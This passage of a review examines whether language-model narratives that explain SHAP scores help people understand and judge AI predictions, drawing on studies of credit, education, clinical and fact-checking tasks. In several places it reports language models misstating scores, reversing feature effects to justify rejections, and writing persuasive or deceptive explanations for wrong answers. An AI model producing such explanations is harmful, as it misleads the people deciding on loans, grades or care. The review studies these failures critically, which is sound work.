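GPT-4 also made plain mistakes. One rejected loan applicant rented his home and had savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks. In the narrative, he lived in his own house and had "significant" savings. Martens and colleagues used GPT-4's first answer rather than picking the best of several, so the example is a fair sample of what a user might see. The narrative also included the savings figure, so a loan officer with only the prose could have caught that error, but not the one about the house.

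In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave the language model less freedom. Their system passes GPT-4o a short list of the most important features, each with its value and SHAP score, plus a note on the format and a sentence about what the model predicts. For one house, the list included 2,090 square feet of living space, with a SHAP score of $16,382, and a second floor of 983 square feet, with a score of $16,217. GPT-4o turned this into a single sentence, rounding the amounts to the nearest hundred dollars, and did not speculate about why buyers like space.

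Users can set the style by writing a few sample narratives. Without samples, GPT-4o's narratives tended to be long-winded and stiff, and described a feature as adding "16382.07 units" to the price. Writing and grading 2,197 narratives cost about $8.44, so it is affordable to include one with every prediction.

### Checking the text against the scores

Explingo's second component grades each narrative. If the grade is too low, the software can show the ordinary chart instead.

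| Quality | What earns full marks | Raw scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everything stated matches the SHAP list; omissions are allowed | 0 or 1 |
| Completeness | Every listed feature appears, with its value and direction | 0 to 2 |
| Fluency | The style matches the sample narratives | 0 to 4 |
| Conciseness | The text stays within a set number of words per feature | 0 to 4 |

GPT-4o assigns the first three grades, and a formula gives the fourth. For *F* features and a limit of *m* words per feature, a narrative of *L* words scores 4 if *L* is at most *Fm*, 0 if it is at least 2*Fm*, and 4 × (2 − *L*/*Fm*) in between. With three features and ten words for each, a 30-word narrative scores 4, a 45-word narrative scores 2, and a 60-word narrative scores 0. Zytek and colleagues multiply accuracy by four and completeness by two, so each grade counts for up to 4 points. None of the four grades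 measures whether a reader understands the prediction, and high grades do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| One written by a person | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| Five written by people | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
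| One by a person, three by the system | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

Samples made the text shorter and more natural but less accurate. Adding narratives that the system had written and graded as accurate and complete recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The grades are open to doubt. GPT-4o agreed with human graders on the accuracy of 96% of 50 test narratives, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same 50. It graded some other narratives badly. It gave zero for accuracy to every narrative in one set about malware, possibly because the texts called files "larger" and the grader had no information about usual file sizes. It also failed a text that correctly reported that a mushroom's lack of odour had raised its predicted risk of being poisonous. Under the best settings, the accuracy grades for the nine individual data sets average 3.2, not the 3.8 given in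 the overall results.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a stricter check. One language model writes the narrative, and another extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, a method adapted from *How good is my story?* (2024). An ordinary program then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches to the first model, which revises the text.

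He and Martens tested this on 100 cases, with four features in each narrative. An older DeepSeek model wrote the first versions, and 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. The researchers had deliberately taken the worst of four sets to leave room for improvement, so 31% overstates the usual error rate. On average, 10% of the ranks were wrong, 4% of the directions and 1% of the values. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the checking and rewriting, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. (The count started at 30 because the checker read one of the same texts differently the second time.)

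Some versions of the system also had a model that suggested ways to make the text flow better. With Claude, these versions still had 28 and 25 faulty narratives after two revisions, and the feature ranks became less accurate. The added model sometimes grouped similar features, which disturbed their order, or proposed reversing a feature's effect to match common sense.

The writing model had the same tendency. For one student, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the original narrative described it as a disadvantage. This kind of error is especially harmful because a strange effect in the scores may be the reader's best clue that the prediction is unreliable. Checking the narrative against the table mostly removed such errors when no one also asked for smoother prose.

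The check counts a value as correct when the narrative does not state it exactly, so vague wording passes. It also does not test added claims, such as the link between health and focus. *How good is my story?* tried to judge these claims by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. He and Martens tried the same measure and found negligible differences between original and revised narratives. A narrative that the system passes as fully faithful can therefore still give a false explanation of why a feature matters.

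### Whether readers like and understand the prose

People generally like narratives. In one survey by Martens and colleagues, 66 members of the public judged the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. Marusich and colleagues describe this result as a comparison with SHAP alone, but the participants saw the story and a list of features, without a SHAP chart. In another survey, 36 data scientists did see a SHAP chart. They found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time, but only 38.9% felt the stories made them more confident in their own understanding.

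A further survey casts doubt on convincingness as a measure. Martens and colleagues showed 82 people images that an AI had mislabelled and asked them to write down what might have caused each mistake. GPT-4 then gave its own account, based on which part of the image, when blurred, changed the AI's answer. People found GPT-4's account at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 wrote its account without this information, so most of the appeal evidently didn't depend on it.

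In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) compared narratives with charts, though with only 20 participants. Twelve preferred narratives overall and four preferred charts. On a five-point scale, participants rated narratives 4.55 for clarity and charts 3.57. They also rated narratives higher for helping them know when to trust the algorithm (3.86 to 3.09), but the researchers didn't test whether participants could actually judge this. The researchers also used their best-rated narratives for the comparison, so typical ones might have scored lower.

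The best evidence that prose improves understanding comes from the last survey by Martens and colleagues. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and to answer the same four questions twice, once with a SHAP chart and once with a narrative. Each question was about a different loan applicant.

| Question | Narrative | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
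| Say how a change in two features would affect the model's decision | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Decide whether to grant credit | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The 50-point difference on the first question is large, but the task favoured the narrative. GPT-4 was instructed to end with a summary, so people could match one summary to another. The second question is a better test because answering it requires some grasp of how the model behaves. The narrative's advantage there was 16 points, which is still statistically significant. The difference on the third question could easily be due to chance.

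The better understanding did not change how often people agreed with the model. The survey didn't compare the credit decisions with what the applicants later did, so it couldn't measure whether the decisions became more accurate. With 68 people, it could also have missed a difference in agreement of ten points or more. But if people had failed to follow the model only because they couldn't read its reasons, a large gain in comprehension should have had some effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found something similar with apartment prices. People who saw a simple model's coefficients became better at predicting its output but did not make better use of it.

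### The same scores as a chart and as text

Narratives usually differ from charts in both content and wording. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the two. They explained the output of QCancer, which estimates a patient's risk of cancer, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Some explanations used SHAP and others used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature at a time to a healthy person's value and records how much the predicted risk changes. The researchers showed Occlusion-1 scores either as a chart or as a plain list of sentences with the same numbers. They showed SHAP only as a chart, because they could not find a short wording that represented it fairly.

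| Self-rated understanding, from 0 to 10 | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of format. Members of the public rated their understanding of the text about one point higher than their understanding of the chart, a significant difference. Medical students reported no such difference. Neither group trusted the text significantly more than the chart of the same scores.

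Rago and colleagues also tested whether participants understood the percentages by asking them to pick the correct meaning from four options. Only the medical students reading about Occlusion-1 did clearly better than guessing. The researchers combined text and charts for this question, so the result doesn't show whether text helps. But 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly identified which feature mattered most for at least three of the four explanations they saw.

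Most participants could read the format well enough to find the most important feature, but they did not understand what the numbers meant. A narrative like Lena's usually leaves the numbers out, and including them does not solve the problem. In one of the study's cases, QCancer estimated a patient's risk of cancer at 31.9%. The text attributed increases of about 31 points to difficulty swallowing, 29 to her age and 22 to indigestion, and with the other three features the total came to about 108. The scores overlap because each symptom counts for more in combination with the rest. Although the sentences are simple, a reader could badly misread them as a breakdown of the 31.9%.

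### Clinicians who saw text added to SHAP

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) measured how much explanations changed clinicians' judgements. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians judged written cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. They used three displays, in an order that varied from person to person: the AI's result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation in words.

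The trial measured acceptance as weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A doctor who first answers 20 and moves to 30 after seeing the AI's answer of 40 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

| Average score | Result alone | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
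|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every measure rose when clinicians saw SHAP and rose again when they also saw a written clinical interpretation. The second increase fits the view that prose makes scores usable. But no clinician saw the text without SHAP, so the trial doesn't show whether a narrative could replace the scores. The text may also have contained medical knowledge that the scores lack, so clinicians might have found it just as persuasive even if they had no trouble reading the chart.

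Participants' answers to the usability questionnaire suggest that many had little trouble with the SHAP chart. On a five-point scale, they rated the system's unnecessary complexity at 1.97 without an explanation, 1.97 with SHAP and 1.94 with SHAP and text. They were also no more likely to say they needed technical support when they saw SHAP than when they saw the result alone. These ratings cover the whole system, so they don't prove that anyone read the chart correctly, but they would be surprising if most users couldn't understand it.

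Like greater reliance, greater acceptance improves decisions only when the advice is better than the clinician's first judgement. If the readable-format view is right, clinicians who understand the AI's reasons will give more weight to sound advice and less to unsound advice. An average weight of 0.73 is consistent with that, but also with clinicians giving more weight to all advice.

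## The view that narratives carry the same limits and add persuasion

Some researchers expect narratives mainly to make people give more weight to all advice, which doesn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Lukassen and colleagues describe narratives written from importance scores as trust heuristics rather than decision aids. Before collecting any data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive narratives would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately.

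The first argument for this view is that putting scores into sentences doesn't add information about whether a prediction is right. Lena's −24 is the amount by which her two failed classes moved the model's prediction. Her teacher needs to know whether that prediction is right, but a feature can move a right or a wrong prediction by 24 points.

Scores also cover only what the model used. Lai and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic comments in which explanations helped people clear harmless comments that the model had flagged, but led them to miss more of the toxic ones. This is probably because readers can see that a highlighted phrase is harmless, but no highlight marks an insult that the model overlooked. Scores can therefore help people judge predictions by exposing some of the model's mistakes.

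### Why a narrative contains no new evidence

Suppose 100 students have exactly Lena's record and 60 of them go on to fail. The model receives the same inputs for all 100, so it produces the same prediction and the same feature-importance scores. A language model given those scores will write much the same text about every student. A reader who already knows that 60 in 100 such students fail can't use the text to tell which ones will fail.

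The example illustrates the proof by Guo and colleagues that an explanation of this kind can't help a perfectly rational reader. The proof assumes that the case *x* and the prediction *ŷ* fully determine the explanation.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the argument survives this as long as the random choices have nothing to do with the outcome. If *s* is the true outcome and *n* is the narrative, Bayes' rule gives

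p(s | x, ŷ, n) = p(s | x, ŷ) × p(n | x, ŷ, s) / p(n | x, ŷ)

Once the case and the prediction are fixed, the wording doesn't depend on whether the student later passes. The top and bottom of the fraction are therefore equal, and the reader's probability doesn't change. The scores don't need a separate term because they also come from the case and the model.

The same reasoning covers rationales, including those from the model that made the prediction. It also holds if the teacher knows something the model doesn't, such as that Lena missed school because of an illness that is now over. That knowledge may well improve the teacher's decision, but the narrative adds nothing to it. The argument fails if the writer adds new facts, such as a note from Lena's school file, or if the reader can't see the inputs. A teacher who sees only the prediction "fail" would learn about the fourteen absences from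 the narrative.

Guo and colleagues also estimated how much explanations alone reveal about the outcome. Their example is deciding from a chest X-ray whether to perform a biopsy. An ideal decision-maker who used everything in the X-ray would score about 25% higher than one who knew only how common the disease was. One who saw only an explanation would gain far less, and would gain less from SHAP or LIME scores than from similar past cases.

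### What a real reader can still gain

No teacher reasons as well as the ideal reader in the proof. Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short of that ideal, and an explanation can help with some of them. It may make it easier for a person to take in a part of the case she has overlooked. A person who doesn't have time to think a case through can check whether the AI's reasons fit what she knows before she follows its advice. But someone who knows nothing about how cases relate to outcomes can't judge the reasons, so they don't help her.

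A narrative may do better than a chart here because it is easier to read and a language model can add background knowledge that a novice lacks, such as why absences matter more in a course where each lesson builds on the last. But this knowledge applies equally to all 100 students with Lena's record, so it would probably do more to help a new teacher see why the prediction is plausible than to help her notice when it is wrong.

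Two experiments tested the effect of giving people extra information chosen to fill a gap in what they know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on a changed scale. One AI used all six facts, so its predictions included information that participants couldn't use. Another AI, about equally accurate, used only the four facts that participants could understand.

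Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with certain features highlighted. To choose which features to highlight, the researchers collected price guesses from other people, then calculated how much each feature contributed to the useful information in the prediction that those guesses lacked.

With the six-feature AI, seeing the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. The reduction was 5.88 points with SHAP values and 6.94 with SHAP values and highlights, so plain SHAP values added nothing and the highlights added about one point. With the four-feature AI, the reduction with highlights was only 5.31 points, below that AI's average of 5.96 across all three displays, so the highlights evidently didn't help and may have done harm. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because they built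 the gap in people's knowledge into the task.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, applied the same idea to text. They trained a small language model to pick out findings that would be useful to someone who already had a recommendation. For findings *S* and a recommendation *Z*, the training rewarded

V = E[best achievable payoff given S and Z] − E[best achievable payoff given Z]

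A finding adds nothing to this value if the recommendation already reflects it. The researchers then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They counted the majority vote of a large pool of annotators as the correct answer. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation from one group of those annotators.

| Further help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
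| Findings from a method that ignores the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Prediction from a model trained on the task | 48.2% |
| Findings chosen to add to the recommendation | 60.9% |

The findings came from conversations that participants could read for themselves. An ideal reader would therefore have gained nothing from the findings, but participants gained eleven points. This rules out the strongest version of the information argument, that text derived from the case can't help anyone. It is weaker evidence for ordinary narratives, because the training rewarded findings that weren't already reflected in the recommendation, while a narrative usually gives the reasons behind the prediction. Findings produced without regard to the recommendation didn't help.

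### What the scores leave open about the model

A teacher might still hope to judge a prediction by working out how the model behaves. For example, she could ask whether the model would still predict that Lena will fail if Lena had missed fewer days. A score of −10 for absences may not answer that question, even though it seems to.

Suppose a model predicts the chance of passing from absences alone, and five levels of absence are equally common. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. The table shows the predictions of three invented models.

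| Days absent | 4 | 9 | 14 (Lena) | 19 | 24 | Average | Lena's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 60% | −10 |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | −10 |
| Model C | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 60% | −10 |

Lena gets the same prediction and the same score from all three models. But if she had missed nine days instead of fourteen, her predicted chance would rise to 70% in model A, fall to 40% in model B and stay the same in model C.

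Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including SHAP. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

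The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to bend like the ones in the table, as most neural networks are. Then, for any behaviour near Lena's case and any score, some model of that type has both, so someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than guessing. In the worst case, any rule for detecting that a model's output rises with a feature will report a rise at least as often when the output falls as when it rises.

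A worst case may be rare in practice, and a teacher who assumes that absences never help can rule out model B. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores show how a change would affect the output. To see whether the problem occurs in ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. They used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Guesses based on SHAP were close to random in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. The reliable approach is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary.

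The theorem is about a model's behavior, not its accuracy, so it doesn't prove that scores are useless for decisions. It does undermine one way of using them to check a prediction. Prose may make it more tempting to misread a score. Many readers will take "her fourteen absences lower her chances" to mean that fewer absences would have raised them. Of the three models, that is true only of model A, and a language model given only the −10 doesn't have enough information to identify the model being described.

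### How the writing adds errors of its own

A narrative may misreport the scores even if the scores describe the model well, and these errors tend to support the prediction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* compared narratives from several language models with the SHAP values behind them. The two most expensive models were the most faithful, while two small ones got the direction of a feature's effect right only 71% to 76% of the time. Of the errors about direction, 86% presented a feature that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

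Some of these mistakes are easy to understand. In a German credit data set, three values that sound like bad signs had improved applicants' chances: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". These values accounted for 43% of the direction errors in that data set. In some narratives, the language model followed what a value would usually suggest instead of its score. In others, it misrepresented the facts to justify the rejection.

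For Lena, such an error might read: "She needs more than ten hours of study a week, which suggests that she is struggling." Her study time had in fact added six points to her chances, and it was the only item in the table that counted against the prediction. A teacher who read this sentence would lose her best reason to doubt the prediction. A check like the one He and Martens built can catch the reversed direction, but it compares the text only with the scores, so it can't detect scores that misrepresent the model.

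A rationale can't miscopy scores because it doesn't use any, but that also leaves readers with nothing to check it against, such as a table of scores that might show when it is misleading. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, models' own explanations helped observers on average but sometimes misled all of them.

### Fluent prose as a reason to believe

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. People who are willing and able to think about the message weigh its arguments, while those who are tired, hurried or uninterested rely more on cues that are easy to notice, such as how expert the source seems or how many arguments it offers. Most people use both routes to some extent.

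Good writing can be such a cue, and often a sensible one with human authors, because someone who understands a case can usually explain it clearly. But a language model can write just as fluently about a wrong prediction as about a right one. Marusich and colleagues point out that it can also make an explanation more persuasive without being more confident in its answer. A hurried teacher who takes clear prose as a sign of accuracy will follow more of the model's advice, including advice that is wrong.

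Careful reading is only a partial defence, because careful readers respond to good arguments and a language model can often find a good argument for a wrong answer. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study faced this problem when they read arguments for the AI's wrong answers to LSAT questions.

Prose can also make an explanation seem much better while adding little to it. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system for explaining clinical predictions. The system's narratives covered features that made up 94% of the total SHAP values, and they scored 0.79 for sensemaking, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values themselves. Narratives that make more sense may help clinicians, but they will also make more sense when the prediction is wrong.

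Marusich and colleagues review many recent experiments on how persuasive language models are. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in multi-turn debates, though its advantage was clear only when it had personal details about the other person. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate explanations or no explanation. Logical messages appear to be more persuasive than emotional ones, so even an unemotional explanation may persuade. However, people trust a text less when they learn that an AI wrote it.

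Debates about opinions differ considerably from a teacher's decision, and a short note about a student doesn't have to be written to persuade. In the closest result in the review, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations. Lukassen and colleagues likewise cite research in which fluency and framing kept people trusting wrong answers. In their own experiment, which varied how persuasive the narratives were, Marusich and colleagues found more reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

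Importance scores may also persuade people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by seven. The AI in that experiment was far more accurate than people alone, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy.

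### When persuasion helps

Those who favour narratives could cite the hotel reviews in reply. If the AI is usually right, a text that persuades people to follow it will often improve their decisions, even if they learn nothing from it. Lai and colleagues treat such gains separately because they come from trusting a more accurate model, but a correct diagnosis helps the patient however the doctor was persuaded to make it.

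The reply is correct when an explanation raises reliance on right and wrong advice by the same number of points. But persuasion can only change the mind of someone who would otherwise have rejected the advice, and people who are good at spotting mistakes reject mostly wrong advice. Suppose that a narrative wins over a share *c* of the cases in which a person would have rejected the AI's prediction, whether the prediction is right or wrong. With *p*, *r1* and *r0* as before, the change in accuracy on a two-option decision is

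ΔA = c × [p(1 − r1) − (1 − p)(1 − r0)]

The first term in the brackets is the share of all cases in which she rejects right advice, and the second is the share in which she rejects wrong advice. Persuasion helps only if the first is larger, which may not be true even when the AI is right most of the time.

| AI right in 70% of cases, *c* = 50% | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice (share of all cases) | Rejects wrong advice (share of all cases) | Change in accuracy |
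|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective teacher | 80% | 60% | 14% | 12% | +1 point |
| More selective teacher | 95% | 60% | 3.5% | 12% | −4.25 points |

The same narratives with the same predictions help the less selective teacher slightly but harm the more selective one considerably. Real narratives may not persuade people equally often when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. If readers resist weak reasons, and the reasons for wrong predictions tend to be weaker, the harm will be smaller. If the writer presents every feature as support for the prediction, as in many of the credit narratives, readers will have less reason to doubt it.

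## The view that the benefit depends on whether the reader can check

Readers who can check a prediction don't have to judge it by how well it is explained. Some researchers therefore think that the choice between a chart and a narrative matters less than whether either one makes the AI's answer easier to verify. An explanation that does this lets people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Otherwise, they can only trust the AI or solve the problem themselves, and a better-written explanation won't help them decide which to do.

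### A maze and an income

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the argument with a maze. An AI reports that the maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only this answer can't confirm it without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it quickly, and if it runs through a wall, she knows to search for herself. Many mathematical puzzles are also slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it may take an enormous search to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

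Such checking can make even a poor AI useful. In another of their examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time on her own. Her AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise every correct answer. She accepts those and handles the other cases herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Explanations that merely persuaded her to follow the AI would not produce this gain, because without checking she would be right only 10% of the time.

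Suppose an AI predicts a high income for a 45-year-old manager. An importance score may show that her degree counted most, and a narrative may add that degrees lead to better-paid jobs, but neither shows what this manager earns. Lena's case is harder still, because her teacher has to judge her result before it exists. Fok and Weld think most tasks are hard to verify whatever the explanation, so they expect little from explanations.

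An explanation can still expose a bad prediction, such as when a heatmap for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. But an AI is often wrong for reasons that sound sensible, and a careful reader may reject a correct answer because the reasons for it look foolish. A reader who does spot a mistake still has to solve the case from scratch.

Whether a reader can check an explanation depends on more than its format. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm as Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the rest of the review may be damning. Faithfulness also matters less on this view, at least for a single decision. A route through a maze is just as useful if the AI guessed the exit first and drew the route afterwards. By the same reasoning,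 a rationale from a second model could help a reader if it points to facts she can check, even though it is no evidence of how the first model made its prediction.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In 21 of the 24 results where it did not, people and AI together failed to achieve complementary performance. In the other three, they achieved it with the explanation, but also with only the prediction and its confidence. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. Four of those five used written rationales, but so did three of the 24, so prose alone does not explain the difference.

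The evidence is weaker than this split suggests, because the theory's proposers decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were public. Complementary performance is also a different standard from improvement over the prediction alone. But the theory does fit a later finding by Senoner and colleagues that factory workers performed better when heatmaps showed them where to look for defects. Such a check works better for confirming a defect than for ruling one out, since a heatmap can't show that the rest of the product is sound, just as a broken route doesn't prove that a maze has no solution.

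### What checking costs

Checking takes effort, and people may decide that it isn't worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as the result of that choice, not as a fixed weakness of human thinking. A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose a correct answer earns *b*, the AI is right with probability *p*, and checking always reveals the truth but costs effort worth *c*. Following the AI blindly earns *pb* on average and checking earns *b* − *c*, so checking pays only if

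c < (1 − p)b

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worthwhile when the effort costs less than 10 cents. If a correct answer earns one cent, the limit drops to a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering its cost, *c*, but it makes little difference when people could easily have solved the problem without it.

The researchers tested this account in five experiments with 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

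| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Compared with the prediction alone, a drawn route reduced over-reliance in 50 × 50 mazes but not detectably in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
| Form of the route | People over-relied more when the route was a list of moves than when it was a line on the maze |
| Visibility of mistakes | Over-reliance fell to 0% when the line turned blue after crossing a wall |
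| Bonus for each correct maze | People over-relied less for 50 cents than for one cent |
| Price of the explanation | Out of a reward of 100 credits, people gave up about 17 more for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one |

In the largest mazes, people were also more accurate when they saw the drawn route than when they saw only the prediction. The written route (e.g. "left, up, right") contained the same information, but people who read it over-relied about as much as those who saw no explanation. So words can make an explanation harder to check, especially when the reader has to match them to a picture. But a list of moves is hardly a narrative, so this doesn't show that prose fails in general.

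The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a line through a wall. A chart of SHAP values has no equivalent. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP gives only a rough idea of a model's behaviour and doesn't necessarily show whether a prediction is true. The 0% figure also comes from only 15 people.

They suggest that Bansal's participants gained nothing from explanations because the reviews were easy to judge without them and the arguments about the LSAT questions were too hard to follow. That may be right, but a theory about the effort of checking can explain almost any disappointing result if researchers estimate that effort after seeing the result. Researchers can estimate the effort independently by measuring what people will pay for an explanation, as in the fifth experiment.

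### Fact-checking with explanations or sources

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which people can check the answer. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool readers. One group saw the ten Wikipedia passages that a search program ranked most relevant. Another saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those passages, including a verdict on the claim, which was right for 78% of the claims.

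| Shown with the claim | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Where it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for and against | – | 73% | 56% | – |

The explanation made people about as accurate as the passages did, in less than half the time. But when it was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. No group in the experiment saw the prediction alone, so it can't show how much of the benefit or harm came from the prose and how much from the prediction.

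The explanations often quoted the passages, which readers in this group couldn't see. Some participants said the quotations had convinced them, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation confirmed that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and that his grave was in New York, but called a claim stating only those two facts false.

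Adding the passages should have solved this problem if people only needed a way to check. Participants who had both the explanation and the passages took slightly longer than those with the passages alone, so they probably read the passages. Yet when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, which was lower than with the passages alone and not significantly better than with the explanation alone. These comparisons are uncertain because each group had only 16 people and the passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. They still suggest that people may not make full use of the evidence once they have read a confident answer.

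More recent language models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, so following them is safer on average. Checking them is also less worthwhile, because (1 − *p*)*b* shrinks as *p* rises. Readers may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

Later research tested whether people do better when they can question the AI. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaole He and colleagues in which 306 people judged loan applications. Some had a fixed display of explanations, some could question a simple rule-based assistant, and some could question a language model. The language model increased engagement and trust, but people also trusted the system when its predictions were wrong. They could ask many questions about a prediction, but no answer could show whether the borrower would repay.

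### Readers who avoid the explanation

In the maze and fact-checking experiments, the explanation was already on the screen. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let people choose whether to see an explanation. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers low risk and the other high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a 2025 version of the paper, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

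Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others earned more if borrowers repaid. Those who earned more from repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute puts the difference in avoidance at about ten percentage points in a version that drew attention to fairness. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the research, puts it at 8.8 points and lists the bonuses as $1.00 for repayment and a fixed $0.50 otherwise.

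The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, and people who learned this were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Someone who wanted the larger bonus could avoid that conflict by not looking at the explanations. This avoidance faded when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial, so the payment didn't make people avoid explanations in general. Whether the AI was fair is also a different question from whether a borrower would repay.

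A second experiment concerned accuracy. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation worth more, because participants would have good grounds to discount the label if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment explicitly guided them through this reasoning.

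The explanation could help here because participants depended on the AI's label and could not correct it without knowing its basis. Lena's teacher would be in the same position if she knew that an illness had caused the absences. A narrative that mentions the absences would show her where her knowledge of the illness matters, though a chart could do the same. Chan's results suggest she might not realise where it matters without help.

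### Making people decide or wait first

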